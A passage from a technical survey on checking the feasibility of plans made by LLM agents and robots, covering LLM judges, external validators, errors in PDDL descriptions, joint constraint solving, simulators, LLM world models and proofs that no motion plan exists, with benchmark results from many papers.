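In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) put a similar checker into a robot that builds with a human partner. The two place colored pieces in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid, and each sees only a flat picture of the structure from one side. A language model first picks a subgoal and then a placement. A Python function checks that the piece is still available and stays inside the grid, that its cells are empty, and that each cell above the ground has something beneath it. If a check fails,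 the function returns the name of the violated constraint, and the model revises the placement, usually keeping the subgoal.

The complete system needed an average of 5.2 steps, compared with 6.4 for a version without the module that guesses the human's hidden goal. Both versions had the checker, so the difference doesn't measure the checker's effect. With only five participants, it is weak evidence even that the module helps. Mangalindan and colleagues list the number of invalid proposals among their measures but don't report it, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes the checker prevented.

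An agent may still make no progress even if every step it takes is feasible. A third robot in the study used a reinforcement-learning policy that could choose only feasible placements, and four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration.

### How well language models judge plans

An LLM judge is the easiest checker to set up because it needs only a question in English, with no files or rules. *ACPBench* measures how often such judges are right, using English questions about 13 planning domains, with answers worked out by planning programs. Its tasks include applicability (whether an action is possible now), reachability (whether a fact can ever become true from the current state) and validation (whether a whole sequence of actions is a plan). Each task has 130 yes-or-no questions and 130 with four options, so guessing scores 50% and 25% respectively. The table gives both scores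 for three of the models, all from 2024.

| Model | Applicability | Reachability | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.9% / 89.2% | 79.2% / 76.9% | 61.5% / 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.4% / 86.9% | 59.2% / 80.8% | 77.2% / 62.9% |
| o1-preview | 93.1% / 95.4% | 86.9% / 86.2% | 90.0% / 63.1% |

GPT-4o was nearly always right about a single action but not much better than a coin toss about a sequence. Even if a judge is right about each step 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all the steps of a 20-step plan right only 54% of the time. The validation questions offer four options: the sequence contains something that isn't an action, contains an inapplicable action, runs but misses the goal, or is a plan. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview did well on the yes-or-no questions but was less reliable at diagnosis, choosing the right option only 63% of the time.

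Judges have improved a great deal since. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked models to sort plans from PlanBench, a common planning benchmark, into valid and invalid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, even at low reasoning effort. At GPT-5's error rate, about four verdicts in a thousand would be wrong, which may be acceptable for copying files but not for making payments.

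There are two reasons to expect worse results in practice. PlanBench's plans are short; Corrêa and colleagues note that its block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. More importantly, the benchmarks state every precondition in the question, whereas a judge that sees only "copy the database to C" has to guess that C might be full.

Verdicts can also change from one run to the next. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini mark the same plans three times against reference solutions. On one set of 50-problem tests, the measured success rate differed by 12 percentage points between markings, and the average difference over seven tasks was 6.8 points. They warn that a judge weaker than the planner may be unable to solve the task, and then can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

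### Can a model check its own plans?

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for checks outside the model. It argues that language models can neither plan nor verify plans, but are very good at suggesting ideas. In its *LLM-Modulo* design, a model proposes a plan and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics, such as VAL, test correctness, while soft critics, which may be language models, judge qualities such as style. If any hard critic rejects the plan, the model receives the objections and tries again. The system returns a plan only when all the hard critics accept it, so it is as sound as those critics even if the model is unreliable.

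Their evidence on planning was strong at the time. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans were executable and reached the goal. When they replaced the names in block-stacking problems with misleading words, none of six models solved more than 26 of 600 problems. This change makes no difference to a classical planner, so the results suggested that the models were recalling familiar plans more than working them out.

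They argue against self-verification because they see no reason why checking an answer should be easier than finding one for a system that retrieves plausible text, even though it is for algorithms. In their tests on graph coloring, where neighboring points must get different colors, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. Letting it criticize its own work made the results worse, because it failed to recognize correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones. When VAL was the critic instead, success reached 82% on block stacking within 15 rounds and 70% on a delivery domain.

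Critics can't help if the model never proposes a good plan. With the misleading names, only about 10% of attempts succeeded even with VAL. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), critics checked plans against a travel benchmark's own constraints, such as the budget, for up to ten rounds. Kambhampati and colleagues report a success rate roughly six times the baseline, but the baseline for GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 0.7%.

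Some language models can now plan, despite claims that they can't. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the strongest classical planner they tested solved 234 with 30 minutes per task on a single processor core. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all names. Its reasoning shows that it recognized four of the domains despite the random names, but it did nearly as well as before on the other four.

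These results measure planning, not self-verification. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded the failures, because a language model doesn't guarantee that its plans are valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. A stronger planner produces fewer invalid plans, but finding them still requires a check.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) reply to the second claim in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Their models criticize and revise their own plans for up to ten rounds, with no outside verifier. On block-stacking problems with three to five blocks, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. Taking a majority vote over five critiques brought Gemini close to its result with a perfect validator. On a harder delivery domain, however, success rose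 only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the small model Gemma 2 27B gained nothing on block stacking.

The critique prompt gives the model every action's preconditions and effects, with instructions to go through the plan in order, test each action, and write out the state that follows. The model thus carries out VAL's procedure itself. The experiment shows that a capable model can do this, and why a designer should write down preconditions even if a language model will do the checking.

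A critic without such a procedure may help very little. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added one to agents that act one step at a time, where a single inapplicable action ends the run. The critic was the same model with the same information, and it had to approve each action. Inapplicable actions ended 66% of the runs, compared with 67% without the critic. The share of runs that used up their call budget rose from 0.6% to 15%, because each rejected proposal counted as a call. The agents could have looked up the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions, and the critic could not look it up. Again, these were older models, but a stronger model would also have this problem, because it can't learn the current state, such as how full a disk is, by reasoning alone.

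Current models can judge short plans well when they have all the rules, so the blanket claim that they can't verify plans is out of date. But when all the rules are available, code can apply them in a fraction of a millisecond and without the errors the models still make. The case for using an LLM judge is therefore strongest when nobody has written the rules.

### When the description is wrong

Even a sound check depends on its model of the world. VAL can apply its three tests correctly and still give a wrong verdict if the files are wrong, as a few small errors in the database example show.

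| Error in the files | Proposed plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Copying lacks the precondition that the original exists | snapshot to A, delete the original, copy to C | passes, although nothing is left to copy |
| Saving the snapshot lacks its effect on free space | snapshot to C, copy to C, delete the original | passes, although C will fill up |
| For safety, copying requires twice the file's size in free space | snapshot to A, copy to C, delete the original | fails, although the plan works |
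| The figure for C's free space dates from before someone removed 400 GB of logs | snapshot to A, copy to C, delete the original | fails, although the plan works |

A missing precondition makes the check too lenient, and an unnecessary one makes it too strict. A missing effect can cause either error. For example, if the description of "delete the logs" omits that this frees space, the validator will reject a plan that clears the logs to make room for a later step.

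The first error has the worst consequence. The description prevents the agent from deleting the database before copying it only by requiring that the original exist when the copy is made. Without that precondition, a validator would approve a plan that destroys the data, and its approval would carry more authority than a language model's opinion. Designers should therefore check most carefully the preconditions of actions that come before or after an irreversible one.

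Old logs are a good place to find such errors. If a past call succeeded but the rules would have rejected it, a precondition is probably unnecessary or a fact is outdated. If a call failed but the rules would have allowed it, a precondition may be missing. Bui and colleagues used a program to derive the rules from records of which actions had succeeded in which states. It recovered 14 of their 16 handwritten rules in the original simulator and 13 in houses it had not seen. The method needs records of failures as well as successes, and it is better not to collect many failures from tools that move money or delete data.

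### Who writes the description

Most of the effort in checking with code or a validator goes into writing and maintaining the description. The 250 lines in *SAGE* cover about ten kinds of action. At the same rate, an agent with 200 tools would need about 5,000 lines, and business software has more exceptions than a toy kitchen. The description also goes out of date. If a provider halves a storage quota, a correct precondition becomes wrong, and no error message appears until a plan fails.

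Language models can draft the statements of what each step needs. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest this, with a human expert correcting the draft once per domain. Measured results without a human are mixed. La Malfa and colleagues had models translate a task from English into PDDL, repair the PDDL in up to four rounds using error messages, and pass it to a classical planner. The table compares this method with having the same model write the plan directly.

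| Model | Task | Plan written directly | PDDL and a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Depots (moving and stacking crates) | 21.3% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Childsnack (serving sandwiches, some gluten-free) | 0% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Depots | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sokoban (pushing boxes) in long corridors | 78% | 20% |

Having the model write PDDL files for a classical planner helped greatly where the model planned badly, but made no difference to Gemini 3 Flash on tasks it already solved. It helped least with problems that are mainly about satisfying constraints, such as fitting meetings into a day. Deciding where two files fit on three servers is also a constraint problem. In the Sokoban example, a model that usually succeeded without PDDL usually failed with it. A classical planner's plan is correct for the PDDL files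 it receives, so much of the remaining failure probably comes from errors in those files, although some of the scores also depend on an LLM judge.

Ramani and colleagues provide the closest comparison for checking. They asked models to judge plans directly and also to translate each plan and its rules into a formal model, which a program then tested to see whether the goal is eventually reached. GPT-5's translations were unusable in 6.9% of cases, and the verdict was right in 95.9% of the rest. The formal method therefore gave a correct answer for about 89% of all plans, compared with 99.6% when GPT-5 judged them directly, and it took three times as long. GPT-4o was correct on about 34% of plans with the formal method and 80% with direct judgment. Of the plans GPT-5 accepted, 0.6% were invalid with the formal method and 0.4% with direct judgment. Formal verification added no safety here because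 the program was checking a description that the model itself had written.

Kawabe and Takano (2026), in *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*, also warn that PDDL can be syntactically correct but logically inconsistent. Their system uses language models to write the PDDL for teams of household robots and revises the prompts when planning fails. It succeeded on 95% of compound tasks but only 60% of vaguely worded ones. The lower rate matters for LLM agents because users rarely word their requests precisely.

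None of these experiments measures how often a model writes a wrong precondition for an ordinary software tool, but they do suggest a division of labor. A description of a tool can be written once, reviewed by someone who knows the tool, tested against logs and used thousands of times. The model then has to supply only the goal, and code can read the current state from the system itself. Translating each request from scratch creates a new chance of error every time, and if the same model writes both the plan and the rules, it may omit the same condition from both.

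### Where a description already exists

Much ordinary software already contains part of the description. A tool's type signature rules out calls with a missing argument or a date where a number belongs. A database schema lists the tables and columns, and its constraints define which changes the database will reject, such as an order for a customer who doesn't exist. Access rules define who may write where. These sources stay current without extra work because the system enforces them.

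Some programs also have a *dry-run mode*, which reports what a command would do without doing it. For example, the file-copying program rsync can list the files it would transfer. A dry run is often the easiest way to check one step, but what it checks varies by program. Rsync's dry run does not test whether the files will fit on the destination disk, so it would not reveal the mistake in the database example. A dry run also starts from the current state of the system, so it can't test the third step of a plan before the first two have happened, unless they can be carried out on a test copy of the system.

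Ready-made descriptions cover form and permission more fully than quantities, and they don't cover whether a plan serves its purpose. For example, *AgenticData* (2025), a system that plans data analyses, checks for errors in grammar, data and meaning before it runs a resource-intensive plan. To find errors of meaning, such as a missing step that the question calls for, it uses language models to compare the plan with the task and with descriptions of the available operations.

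Other tasks have no usable description. Nobody has written down the preconditions for using someone else's website, operating an office program through its graphical interface, or persuading a supplier to deliver early. An LLM judge is then often the only check available before the agent acts. It will do better if the designer has it list each step's preconditions, look up the ones it can, and write out the state after each step. If the judge can only guess whether a precondition holds, the agent should treat a favorable verdict on it as "unknown" and check the precondition before doing anything it can't undo.

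## Checking a whole sequence of steps together

In the database example, a check that looks at each file separately accepts server C for the snapshot and for the copy, even though the server can't hold both.

A plan validator catches the conflict, but it tests only the plan it receives, with both locations filled in. If that plan fails, the failure doesn't show whether "save, copy, delete" could work with other locations. To find out, a program has to treat the locations as unknowns and solve for them together.

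### Constraints that link steps

Let $x$ be the server for the snapshot and $y$ the server for the copy. The agent must have write access to both, and for every server $s$,

$$400\,[x=s] + 600\,[y=s] \le \mathrm{free}(s),$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the equality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A check of one step leaves out one of the two terms on the left, which is why it accepts C both times. With both terms, the only solution is $x = A$ and $y = C$. Code can find it by trying all nine pairs. With twenty files and ten servers there would be $10^{20}$ combinations, and the designer would need a constraint solver, a program that can rule out many combinations at once.

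Garrett and colleagues also describe a robot's plan skeleton as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, a set of unknowns whose values must together meet certain conditions. In their example of the pot and the stove, the pot must rest stably in its final position, the arm must be able to reach that position with the chosen grasp, and no path may pass through an obstacle.

Some robot planners adjust all the unknowns at once by numerical optimization. Others use samplers, small programs that each propose values to meet a few of the conditions. One sampler might propose a grasp and a final position, and a second would then compute an arm configuration that fits both. If the second finds none, the planner discards the pair. A database agent can work the same way by picking a server for the snapshot and then checking which servers still have room for the copy. If the snapshot is on C, no server has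 room for the copy.

Steps that share no unknowns or resources don't need a joint check. If the agent must also fix a typo in a web page, that edit has nothing to do with where the files go, so code can check it separately. A designer can therefore start by listing what the steps share, such as disk space, a budget, a deadline or a file that only one program may open at a time.

### Three orders of work

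A planner has to find both a sequence of actions and values for the unknowns. Garrett and colleagues distinguish three strategies by the order in which planners find them, and each strategy has a counterpart in LLM agents.

| Strategy | In an LLM agent | Cheaper when |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sequence first | the model writes a whole plan, then code looks for values that make it work | plans are cheap to write and values are expensive to find |
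| Satisfy the constraints first | code lists the usable resources, then the model plans with the list | the list is short and cheap to make, and each planning attempt is expensive |
| Interleave | code tests the unfinished plan each time the model adds a step | many plans look plausible but few can work |

Finding the sequence first suits many everyday robot tasks, because a task planner can often write a skeleton quickly, while finding grasps and paths takes much longer. In software, writing the plan often takes longer than checking the constraints. Looking up the free space on three servers takes a fraction of a second, but a language model may need many seconds to write a plan. It is then better to satisfy the constraints first by giving the model a list of writable servers and their free space. The model may still put both files on C, so code should also test the finished plan.

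A list made in advance is impractical when the environment is large. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, give the example of a customer record that points to an account, which points to a policy containing the exception that decides the outcome. If each of $D$ lookups reveals which of $K$ records to read next, an agent that reads one record at a time needs at most $D+1$ reads. An agent that must choose all its reads in advance needs on the order of $K^D$. For three lookups with ten options each, that is four reads compared with roughly a thousand.

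This is a worst case, and the measured difference was smaller. Li and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to six reads for each step it was trying to predict. On the hardest tasks of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the success rate was 53.9% when the model chose its reads one by one and 38.0% when it chose them all beforehand. On the easiest tasks, the rates were 87.6% and 82.2%.

Interleaving saves work because adding steps to a plan never removes constraints. If no values satisfy the conditions of the first four steps, adding a fifth can't make the plan feasible, so the planner can abandon every continuation. To get the full benefit, the planner must be able to change the values it chose for earlier steps. For example, a database agent that tests its plan after adding "copy" should solve for both locations again. If it keeps the snapshot fixed on C, it will find that the copy doesn't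 fit and may wrongly conclude that the task is impossible.

### Choosing one step at a time

The robot experiments in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* measure what a joint check adds. They compare the planner Text2Motion with versions of SayCan and Inner Monologue, two systems from 2022 that choose one action at a time. At each step, SayCan scores every available action on its usefulness, as rated by a language model, and its chance of success in the current state. It then executes the action with the best combined score. Inner Monologue works similarly but also gives the model text feedback on what has happened so far.

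Text2Motion plans the whole sequence before the robot moves. For each action $t$, it has a learned estimate $Q_t(s_t, a_t)$ of the probability of success in state $s_t$ with details $a_t$, such as a grasp position. A second learned model predicts the state that follows. The planner then chooses the details of all $H$ actions together to maximize the estimated probability that every action succeeds:

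$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} Q_t(s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose a robot must pick up a hook and use it to pull a box closer. In this invented example, grasping the hook near the middle succeeds with probability 0.95, but the robot then has only a 0.2 chance of reaching the box, so its overall chance of success is 19%. Grasping near the end succeeds with probability 0.85, and the pull then succeeds with probability 0.9, for an overall chance of about 77%. A method that scores only the next action would choose the middle grasp, even though multiplying the probabilities of both steps shows that the end grasp is more likely to succeed overall.

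The experimenters tested the methods on six simulated tasks with boxes, a rack and a hook on a table, and ran each task with ten random arrangements. In one task, the robot had to move two boxes out of the way before it could push a third under the rack. Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of runs overall, compared with 13% for the step-by-step methods. On the first two tasks, the step-by-step methods completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but finished no more than 20% of the runs, because they chose early grasps and positions without considering the actions that depended on them. The step-by-step methods had the advantage of being able to choose a new action after a failure, whereas Text2Motion could adjust only the details of its remaining actions. Inner Monologue's text feedback made almost no difference.

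Ten runs per task are enough to show a gap this large, but not to rank methods that differ by ten or twenty points. The language models, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002, are long out of date. A current model would write better plans, but it would still lack some of the information it needs, because the scene description in three of the tasks did not indicate whether a box was within reach.

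The same three tasks have hidden reach problems, which make testing during planning worth the effort. One version of the planner had the language model write several complete plans and then tested them. It did well when the instruction and the scene description made the right actions clear, but on these three tasks it found no acceptable plan about 80% of the time. It succeeded in 10% of runs on the easiest task and in none on the other two. Another version tested each action as it extended the plan, and each time it added an action, it chose the details of the earlier ones again. This version found a plan more than 90% of the time on these tasks and succeeded in 40% to 60% of runs.

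Text2Motion combines whole-plan generation with step-by-step search. It first has the language model generate complete plans. If none passes, it adds one tested action and has the model plan again from the predicted state. On the two hardest tasks, its successful plans needed about three such additions on average. This is a sensible default for software agents too, because a capable model's first plan will often pass, making the slower search unnecessary.

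Learned estimates can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. For example, the estimated chance of successfully putting down a dish might be high even when the robot isn't holding one. Text2Motion therefore uses several estimates and rejects an action if they differ too much. An LLM agent could take a similar precaution by asking a judge several times, although this won't catch an error that the judge makes every time.

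### Testing each step in a simulator

A planner can run each action in a physics simulator instead of relying on learned estimates. Kwon and Kim (2025) built such a planner in *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling*. A classical planner first produces 30 different skeletons, which the system merges into a graph of possible next actions. For each action, the system samples a grasp or position, computes an arm configuration and looks for a collision-free path. It then simulates the action and checks whether the result matches the intended effect. The simulation catches failures that geometric checks alone would miss, such as an object slipping from the gripper or a stack collapsing.

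A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) uses images of the states that passed to pick the most promising one. If five attempts to extend the plan fail, the model also chooses which earlier state to return to. Because the simulator determines feasibility, a bad suggestion from the model wastes time but can't make an infeasible action pass.

Kwon and Kim tested the planner on restacking blocks and on cooking food in a cluttered kitchen. They compared it with PDDLStream, a conventional TAMP planner, and LLM³, in which a language model proposes both the actions and their numerical details. Each method had ten minutes per problem. The table gives success rates over ten problems and the average planning time of the successful runs.

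| Planner | 3 blocks | 6 blocks | 3 foods | 6 foods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with model guidance | 100%, 67 s | 80%, 267 s | 90%, 86 s | 100%, 120 s |
| Same, but the model doesn't choose where to return | 100%, 55 s | 50%, 254 s | 90%, 80 s | 100%, 119 s |
| PDDLStream | 90%, 0.8 s | 0% | 30%, 44 s | 0% |
| LLM³ | 100%, 6 s | 30%, 271 s | 90%, 85 s | 0% |

The simulator is a poor choice for the easiest problems, where PDDLStream was about eighty times faster and nearly as reliable. Simulation also takes longer as plans grow. But with six blocks or six foods, PDDLStream never finished in time. The reported times make the weaker planners look faster than they are, because they exclude runs that failed after ten minutes.

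A simulator can also model the world incorrectly. When Kwon and Kim ran five-block plans on a real robot, two of the five trials failed because the camera gave the wrong position for a partly hidden block, even though the plans were feasible in the simulator.

### Leaving steps to the planner

A joint check is easier to satisfy if the language model doesn't specify every action. In *Guiding Long-Horizon Task and Motion Planning with Vision Language Models* (Yang, Garrett and colleagues, 2024), a model proposes only subgoals, such as an open fridge door or a chicken leg in the pot. A task and motion planner then works out how to reach each one and can add actions that the model left out. If the planner fails, it reports which objects were in the way, and the model writes new subgoals. The paper tests this system, VLM-TAMP, on making chicken soup in simulated kitchens, which took 30 to 50 actions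 and involved up to 21 objects.

The comparison system had the same model, GPT-4o-mini, write the actions themselves. Its planner could fill in grasps and paths but could add no actions except movements of the robot's base. In 30 trials per method at each level of difficulty, VLM-TAMP succeeded 50% to 100% of the time, and the comparison system never did. VLM-TAMP completed 72% to 100% of its subproblems on average, compared with 15% to 45%. The planner usually had to add only one or two actions to clear an obstacle, but the plan failed without them. Yang and colleagues don't report planning times.

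These figures measure whether a plan was feasible better than they measure whether it would produce the right dish. A run counted as a success if the planner could carry out everything the model had proposed, so a model that left out the salt could still score 100%. The comparison system scored 0% partly because adding actions was banned. Even so, the experiment supports asking a model for states to reach when a reliable lower-level system can find the actions to reach them. For example, a database agent could propose the state "a copy exists on another server" and let code choose the location.

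VLM-TAMP carries out each subgoal before it plans the next, so it doesn't check the whole task jointly. Yang and colleagues assume that the robot can't get irreversibly stuck. A kitchen robot can usually move a pot again if it is blocking a drawer. A database agent can also move a snapshot from C to A, but it can't restore a deleted database if no copy exists. A software agent that plans in stages should therefore check everything up to and including the next irreversible step together.

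### Rehearsing on a copy

Software agents have no general equivalent of a physics simulator, but they can sometimes use the real program safely in a sandbox or a staging copy. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where the agent's actions can't affect anything outside. A *staging copy* is a second installation of a system, which its owners use for testing. Unlike a dry run, either one lets the agent carry out the first step and then test the second in the resulting state.

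A staging copy must reproduce whatever might make the plan fail. Companies often fill such copies with a small sample of their data. If the test database takes up 6 GB instead of 600 GB, both files fit on C and the rehearsal succeeds, although the real plan will fail. Permissions can differ too, for example if every test account has administrator rights. It helps to compare quotas, file sizes and access rights between the two systems before trusting a rehearsal.

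Many systems have no usable copy for testing plans. Li and colleagues point out that a company's workspace may contain millions of records under different privacy and access rules, which can make copying it impractical or forbidden. Trying several plans on the live system is also unsafe, because if one plan deletes a file, the file will be missing when the others run and may be impossible to recover.

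### Language models that imitate the environment

When there is no copy of the system to test on, a language model can simulate it. The model receives a description of the system, the actions so far and the next action, and predicts what the system would return. Researchers call such a model a *world model*. If its predictions were reliable, an agent could test any plan without acting on the real system.

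In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol does this. They compared a plain prompt with Trace2Env, a system that gives the model notes and examples from past sessions and keeps a record of the current state. GPT-5.2 rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The table shows these ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 50 means a middling rating, not that half the predictions were right.

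| Environment | Format, plain prompt | Factual accuracy, plain prompt | Factual accuracy, Trace2Env | Price and time per prediction, Trace2Env |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 66.2 | 41.7 | 50.5 | $0.21, 41 s |
| Software projects | 70.0 | 57.8 | 61.9 | $0.20, 25 s |
| Android apps | 94.2 | 47.9 | 51.6 | $0.31, 46 s |
| Websites | 92.8 | 37.6 | 43.6 | $0.39, 18 s |

The predicted web pages were plausible far more often than they were correct. This is a serious fault in a feasibility check, because an agent can't easily tell a merely plausible page from a correct one.

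Errors can also make an agent's failed actions appear to succeed. Long and colleagues had an agent attempt 100 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, while a model with a plain prompt imitated the game. The agent succeeded in 97% of the tasks, but when the experimenters replayed the same actions in the real game, the success rate was 3%. In one example, the agent used the command "put", which the game doesn't support, and the imitation reported that the object was in place. Everything afterwards was consistent with this mistake. With Trace2Env, the agent succeeded in 88% of tasks in the imitation and 85% in the replay. On SciWorld, a game about science experiments, the success rate in the replay rose only from 45% to 60%, although the agent succeeded in 85% of tasks when it played the real game.

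Training helps in small, closed worlds. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that models trained on records of ALFWorld and SciWorld predicted the next state with 99% and 98% accuracy, while prompted models did not get past around 55% on a simulated web shop. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), training raised human-judged accuracy from 13% to 61% on the customer service benchmark τ²-bench. But training on old records cannot give a model current facts, such as how much space server C has today.

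Li and colleagues address this by letting the imitating model query the real system, using only commands that change nothing, and run short Python programs to work out the result. They tested the small model Qwen3.5-35B on 64 tasks from each of two benchmarks. Without queries, it predicted the system's next response correctly about 7% of the time on AppWorld and 6% on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. With up to six queries per prediction, it was right 41% of the time on AppWorld and 82% on OfficeBench. Choosing plans with this method also led to higher task success than choosing them with *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a version of the same model trained to imitate seven kinds of environments, by an average of about 12 percentage points.

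Even 82% is low for a long plan, since five independent predictions would all be right only 37% of the time. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, likewise found that language models predict the next state of a computer well but get much worse over whole procedures. Not every error matters, however, so a more informative test is whether rehearsals help an agent finish its tasks. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rehearse 16 candidate plans per task, choose the best and carry it out. The table compares the results with those of real attempts. Its figures for rehearsal without queries pool the success rates Li and colleagues report for each group of tasks.

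| Benchmark | One real attempt | Best of 16 rehearsals, no queries | Best of 16 rehearsals, with queries | Best of 16 real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 64.0% | 22.6% | 78.7% | 94.5% |
| AppWorld | 72.0% | 13.3% | 65.3% | 93.7% |
| OfficeBench | 47.7% | 16.3% | 52.7% | 62.3% |

Rehearsal without queries was much worse than no rehearsal. With queries, it helped on two benchmarks but did worse on AppWorld than attempting each task once, probably because an agent that acts for real sees true responses and can adapt. Combining four predictions for each step raised the AppWorld figure to 77.8% but took more computation. Real attempts in a resettable copy were better throughout, so a sandbox is worth building where possible.

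Querying the real system during a rehearsal can give misleading results, because the system doesn't reflect the rehearsed steps. In the database example, the snapshot hasn't actually been saved on C, so if the imitating model queries C for its free space, the server correctly reports 900 GB. The model must subtract the snapshot's 400 GB, or it will wrongly approve the copy. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that prompted models have particular difficulty predicting transitions that involve arithmetic. Ordinary code should therefore keep the running totals of disk space, money and time, and the language model should predict only what the code can't.

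Each prediction also takes time and money. At Trace2Env's prices, rehearsing one ten-step plan on a website costs about $3.90 and takes three minutes, and five alternatives cost nearly $20. Imitating a terminal with a plain prompt costs about $0.04 per prediction but takes 26 seconds. The expense and delay may be reasonable before an agent changes a company's payroll, but not before it renames a file. Even then, if a plan succeeds in an imitated environment, its feasibility should still count as "unknown". If the rehearsal predicts a failure, the agent has something specific to check in the real system.

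## Telling "no plan found" from "no plan exists"

An agent that has tried several locations for its files without success may have missed one that works, or there may be none. It should keep looking if a working location exists, and otherwise stop or change the task. Robot planners often face the same choice.

### Why a timeout proves nothing

A robot arm with six joints has too many configurations to test them all, so most motion planners pick configurations at random, discard those in which the arm would hit something, and link neighbors wherever the arm can move freely between them. If the links connect the start to the goal, the planner has a path. Such a planner is *probabilistically complete*, which means that if a path exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as sampling continues. If there is no path, the planner can run forever. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025)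 conclude in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* that a timeout does not guarantee that no path exists.

Suppose the only route leads through a gap that fills a millionth of the configuration space, and one sample in the gap is enough to find the route. After a million samples, the probability that the planner has still missed it is $(1-10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 37\%$. After five million, it is 0.7%. But the planner has no measurement of the gap's size, so it can't calculate how many samples would be enough.

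As Li and Dantam explain in *Infeasibility Proofs in Task and Motion Planning*, a robot can respond to a timeout by spending more time on the same movement or asking the task planner for a different plan, but it has no firm basis for choosing. An LLM agent is worse off, because a language model may keep proposing the same few plans and might never propose one that works, even with unlimited time.

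### A wall between start and goal

A program can look for a proof while the planner looks for a path. Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, define such a proof as a closed surface in the configuration space. The surface must lie entirely inside the obstacle region, where the robot collides with something, and it must separate the start from the goal. In symbols, it consists of the configurations $q$ with $\mathcal{M}(q) = 0$, and

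$$\mathcal{M}(q_{\text{start}})\,\mathcal{M}(q_{\text{goal}}) < 0.$$

The function $\mathcal{M}$ therefore has opposite signs at the start and the goal. Since it changes continuously along any path between them, every such path must cross the surface where $\mathcal{M}$ is zero, and the robot is in collision there. For an arm with two joints, this surface is a closed curve on a plot of the two joint angles. Each further joint adds a dimension. The surface is an infeasibility certificate because a second program can check it without using any information about how the first one found it.

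Li and Dantam use machine learning to find the surface, with data from a sampling planner that runs alongside. Their program trains a classifier to separate the sampled configurations that the planner can connect to the start (or to the goal) from all the others. The classifier's boundary is the candidate surface. The program cuts this surface into small pieces and tests whether they lie in the obstacle region. If it finds a collision-free point on the surface, it passes the point to the planner, which may find a path through it, and then retrains the classifier. Given enough time, the program and planner return either a path or a proof that none exists. There is no fixed limit on how long this takes, so a run that stops early still ends in "unknown".

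In the earlier version of this method, cutting up and testing the surface took over 95% of the running time. The 2024 version does this work on a graphics processor, which makes it roughly a hundred times faster. Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026), in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, trace the edge of the obstacle region instead of learning a surface. Thomas and colleagues divide the configuration space into a grid and mark cells as blocked until the start and goal are in separate regions. The table gives the average time each method took to establish infeasibility in its test scenes.

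| Method | Four joints | Five joints | Six joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Dantam, learned surface | not tested | 8 and 22 s | 58 and 59 s |
| Rath and colleagues, traced boundary | 3 to 7 s | 82 to 261 s | runs out of memory |
| Thomas and colleagues, grid | 0.6 to 136 s | 6 to 364 s | needs an extension |

The table gives only a rough comparison because the computers and many of the scenes differed. Rath and colleagues report "under four minutes" for five joints in their abstract, but two of their three scenes took slightly longer. They report that their method is about twice as fast as Li and Dantam's older version with five joints, but they don't compare it with the 2024 version, which was considerably faster on similar scenes.

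Rath and colleagues' method has the advantage of identifying the objects in the way. If the start and the goal are in separate regions, the straight line between them must cross the edge of the obstacle region. From these crossings, the program follows the edge in small steps, recording the nearest obstacle at each point. It then counts how often a ray from the start and a ray from the goal cross the edge, which shows whether the edge separates the start from the goal. A planner can use the resulting list of blocking obstacles to work out what to move.

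The guarantee depends on step size. When Rath and colleagues tried a coarse setting of 0.3 on a simple example, the program traced a narrow region wrongly and reported that no path existed between two points that could be connected. They estimate how fine the steps must be for each robot, but they have not proved that the estimate is sufficient. For the scenes with the PackBot robot, they estimated a limit of 0.101 and used a setting of 0.1. Li and Dantam's 2024 version also depends on a fine enough division, because it tests many points on the surface instead of each whole piece.

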